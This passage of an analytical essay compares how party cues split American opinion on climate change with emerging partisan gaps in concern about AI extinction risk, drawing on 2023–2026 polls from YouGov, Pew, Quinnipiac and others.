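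Their essay also shows that at times more than half of all climate stories mentioned Democratic politicians, while fewer than a tenth have recently mentioned Republicans. Between 90% and 100% of the Democrats' messages accepted the science or called for cuts in emissions. Republicans were less consistent than their reputation suggests. Under President George W. Bush, fewer than 20% of their messages cast doubt on the science. In President Obama's second term, over 40% opposed either the science or climate policy.

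Al Gore, the former Democratic vice-president, is their main example. In 2007, the year after his documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out, he featured in nearly a quarter of network television reports on climate change and in more than half of those on Fox News, which has a largely conservative audience. Republicans who learned about global warming from Fox that year would mostly have seen reports featuring a politician they had probably voted against.

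Timing alone is weak evidence. Politicians talk most about the climate when they want to pass a law, so Republicans might have been reacting to the prospect of a carbon tax. Merkley and Stecula therefore ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Republicans who read that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science gave more sceptical answers. The participants weren't typical voters, and reading one text is very different from following the news for years, but random assignment rules out the carbon tax as an explanation for this result.

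In the experiment, an endorsement of climate science from the other party was enough to make Republicans more doubtful, even though it was true and exaggerated nothing. If real news works the same way, the parties could have split over climate change even without exaggerated warnings.

### Organised doubt and Republican leaders

The better-known explanation is that industry groups and conservative think tanks deliberately spread doubt, and that journalists helped by giving both sides equal space. Historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argued this in their 2010 book *Merchants of Doubt*.

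Merkley and Stecula looked for doubt about climate science in news coverage and found little. Between 1984 and 2014, people or groups who denied climate change appeared in at most 25% of articles about it. Industry groups appeared more often over time, but denied the science in only 16% of their messages, mostly around the negotiation of the 1997 Kyoto climate treaty. Stories that stressed scientific uncertainty fell from nearly 45% of coverage in 1997 to about 10% in 2014. The researchers also classified articles by hand, and judged that only 8% either gave doubters equal standing or leaned towards rejecting the science.

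These figures show that organised doubt seldom reached the public through the news Merkley and Stecula studied, though it could have reached people in other ways. Dunlap, in *Climate-Change Views*, points to conservative commentators such as the radio host Rush Limbaugh, who attacked both the evidence and the proposed emissions cuts from the 1990s onwards. Dunlap thinks their campaign, with Gore as a particular target, helped to turn Republican leaders sceptical, and that voters followed. Merkley and Stecula accept that the industry's efforts may have influenced Republican office-holders. Gore's prominence would then be part of both explanations, since Republicans heard from him and also heard their own side attack him.

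John McCain's 2008 presidential campaign was a rough test of the theory that voters follow their own leaders. McCain, the Republican candidate, favoured cutting emissions, and Dunlap wondered beforehand whether his voters would come to agree. According to Anthony Leiserowitz, who directs Yale's programme on climate communication, the share of Republicans who believed in climate change peaked during the campaign and then dropped 14% by 2010 (Axios, 2018). That fits the theory, but it also fits the opposing one, because the drop came after a Democrat who wanted climate laws had become president. McCain also did little to improve Republicans' trust in climate news, and their suspicion of it rose by seven points between the polls of March 2008 and March 2009.

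*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compares climate change and evolution, two subjects on which many conservatives doubt the scientific consensus. News consumption was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change, but it made no difference to their doubts about evolution. Political argument in the news would produce that pattern, but a general dislike of science would not. Tesler's comparison doesn't settle which party's politicians persuaded conservatives. The econometrician Jan Magnus, in a working paper on American climate opinion, finds that social pressure matters much more than the media. Both could be right if a few attentive people learn their party's position from the news and pass it on to their neighbours.

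None of these explanations depends on exaggerated warnings. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (Guber, 2013) used Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 to compare concern about global warming with concern about other environmental problems, and found similar party patterns. This makes it harder to blame climate advocates for the partisan split, since Gore's film and the IPCC's mistakes had nothing to do with those other problems.

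### What would isolate exaggeration

The case for blaming exaggeration rests mostly on timing. The Big Think post argued that advocates had made their message easy to dismiss by dramatising hurricanes and other severe impacts. An essay on "apocalypse fatigue" in Common Dreams (2009) cited a Pew Research Center poll in which belief that the planet was warming fell from 71% to 56% in the 18 months to October 2009. But those months also included a financial crisis and a change of president, and many Americans had more urgent worries than the climate.

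Separating the effect of exaggeration from that of party would take an experiment that varies both. Some participants would read an accurate warning and others an exaggerated one, and half of each group would believe it came from a Democratic senator, the other half from a scientist with no known politics. Some participants would also have to learn that the warning was exaggerated. Suppose Republicans who read nothing rated their belief in the danger at 50 out of 100, and those who read the senator's accurate warning rated it at 46. If those who read the senator's exaggerated warning also rated it at 46, the exaggeration would have done no extra harm. If they rated it at 40, and the scientist's exaggerated warning also left belief six points lower than the accurate one, exaggeration would be a cause in its own right.

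Researchers could also search news archives for climate warnings and mark each one as within or beyond the published science of its day. They could then check whether Republican doubt rose more after warnings that went beyond the science, controlling for how often Democrats were in the news.

No published study seems to have done either. The best hint that tone matters comes from the 63-country trial, where the gloomy message seemed to reduce support for climate policy among doubters, but that message may not have exaggerated anything. Exaggeration may have deepened the partisan divide over climate, but the evidence that party cues did so is much stronger.

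### Liberals moved first on AI

Americans' fear of extinction by AI did not clearly divide along party lines in 2023. That April, the polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race". About 46% chose one of the two most concerned answers. When YouGov asked 1,989 adults the same question in November, 43% did so.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026. If each survey included about 300 people from each group, chance alone would rarely move a figure by more than eight points, so the liberal rise is almost certainly real, while the one-point conservative fall is too small to distinguish from chance.

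Belief in this risk has therefore begun to follow politics without any visible backlash on the right. There may still have been a hidden one. Conservatives' belief stayed flat over those three years, but AI improved enormously in that time, and the events that alarmed liberals might have alarmed conservatives too if something had not held them back.

Republican opinion has shifted on a different question, which asks how people feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) reports that between 2023 and June 2026, the share who felt more concerned than excited rose from 46% to 56% among Democrats and fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, among whom the share rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, among whom it fell 14 points.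 Among Republicans overall, the share who felt equally concerned and excited rose by nine points, and the share who were mainly excited rose by one.

The decline among Republicans can't be a reaction to Coxon and Hubinger, because Pew finished its survey in June. It also began before Trump returned to office in 2025, with the figure falling from 59% to 55% by 2024. Expected job losses may explain part of the rise among Democrats. The share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, while the Republican share hardly changed.

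### Polls around the September warnings

The research firm Public First polled 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September, within a week of Coxon's resignation, about how great a risk AI posed of destroying humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly do so, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, remarked on how closely the two political sides agreed. *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, from the left-leaning Talking Points Memo, also reported "little difference" between them.

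Voters on the left and right agreed less than either outlet implied. The poll sorted people by their vote in the 2024 presidential election, and 17% on each side thought extinction almost certain. But adding up the three answers that indicated at least a moderate risk gives 61% of voters on the right and 72% on the left. That 11-point gap is nearly as wide as the 14-point gap in support for pausing AI development. The sides differed more in their margins of support for a pause over carrying on, which were 58% to 28% on the left and 44% to 40% on the right.

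Other polls in 2026 asked different questions. In March, YouGov asked about the end of the human race through any technology, not just AI. Fox News (2026) surveyed voters in May. YouGov asked about the pace of AI in July and about its risks in September (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). The Associated Press and the research centre NORC also asked about the pace of AI in late September (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*).

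| Poll, 2026 | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, March | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| Fox News, 15–18 May | Gives priority to protecting the public interest | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Fox News, 15–18 May | The US should coordinate with other countries on AI | about 60% | about 40% | about 20 |
| Pew Research Center, June | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 56% | 49% | 7 |
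| YouGov, 25–27 July | AI is advancing too quickly | 68% | 56% | 12 |
| Politico, 13–15 September (by 2024 vote) | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| YouGov, 18–21 September | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |

The poll questions differ too much to show that the warnings drove the parties apart, even though the last two gaps are about twice as wide as most of the earlier ones. "Very serious" is a stronger answer than "concerned", and people who would agree on a mild answer often split on a stronger one. The July and late-September polls on pace are the most comparable. Democrats were eight points higher in the second and Republicans two points lower, which would match the trend since 2023, but the polls had different pollsters and answer options, which could easily explain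 differences of that size.

Wording also explains why the overall level of fear seems to vary so much. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". People can be concerned about an event without thinking it likely. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June, in which 27% thought that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Only 6% of all voters surveyed named AI as one of their top two issues, and about 2% both named it and thought extinction from AI was likely.

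Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% must hold both opinions. Distrust of the people who build AI evidently doesn't stop Americans from fearing it, and may be one reason they do. Someone who thinks Anthropic's executives are dishonest has no reason to feel safer when they call their product dangerous.

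The warnings seem to have changed opinion less than the attention they got would suggest. In the same poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves.

### Whether AI will follow climate

The flat conservative line in YouGov's figures does not rule out a later fall, because the left also moved first on climate. Between 1997 and 2008, the share of Democrats who thought global warming had begun to have effects rose from 46% to 76%, while the Republican share slipped only from 47% to 41%. Most of the Republican decline came after 2008, with the share reaching 28% by 2026.

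Trump and Sanders, who sits with the Democrats in the Senate, have already taken opposite sides on AI. If Merkley and Stecula are right that people react against cues from the opposing party, this should happen among both liberals and conservatives. Liberals may have grown more afraid of AI partly because Trump embraced it, and a campaign against AI led by Democrats could make Republicans less afraid. The attacks on Coxon as a supposed Democratic operative fit this pattern.

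Trump's objection differs from the objection that split the parties over climate. He argues that slowing down would let China take the lead, and a Republican can agree with that and still believe that AI is dangerous. Limbaugh attacked the evidence for warming as well as the remedies. In Fox's poll, the parties were also much further apart on working with other countries than on protecting the public. But conservatives disliked a proposed remedy in the climate dispute too, and disliking a remedy gives people a motive to doubt the danger.

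Neither party has yet won broad public trust on AI. About four in ten Americans in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on the issue, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own side would handle it better. Two-thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which also surveyed Americans in 2026, concludes that either party could gain by persuading the public it has the right approach. Clearer Thinking, using data from October 2025, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on people's overall concern about AI. Sanders has appeared with Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, a pairing that would be hard to imagine on climate.

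Support for AI regulation is too broad to come from only one party. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Even if Republicans were only a quarter of adults and all the opponents were Republicans, just over a third of Republicans would be opposed.

This agreement may be weak because so few voters rank AI among their main concerns. People rely most on politicians' cues for subjects they have thought little about, so the parties could more easily divide voters on AI. Merkley and Stecula's experiment would be easy to repeat while many Republicans are still undecided. Researchers could show them Hubinger's warning with an endorsement from Sanders, Bannon or nobody, and see whether the name alone changes how many believe it.
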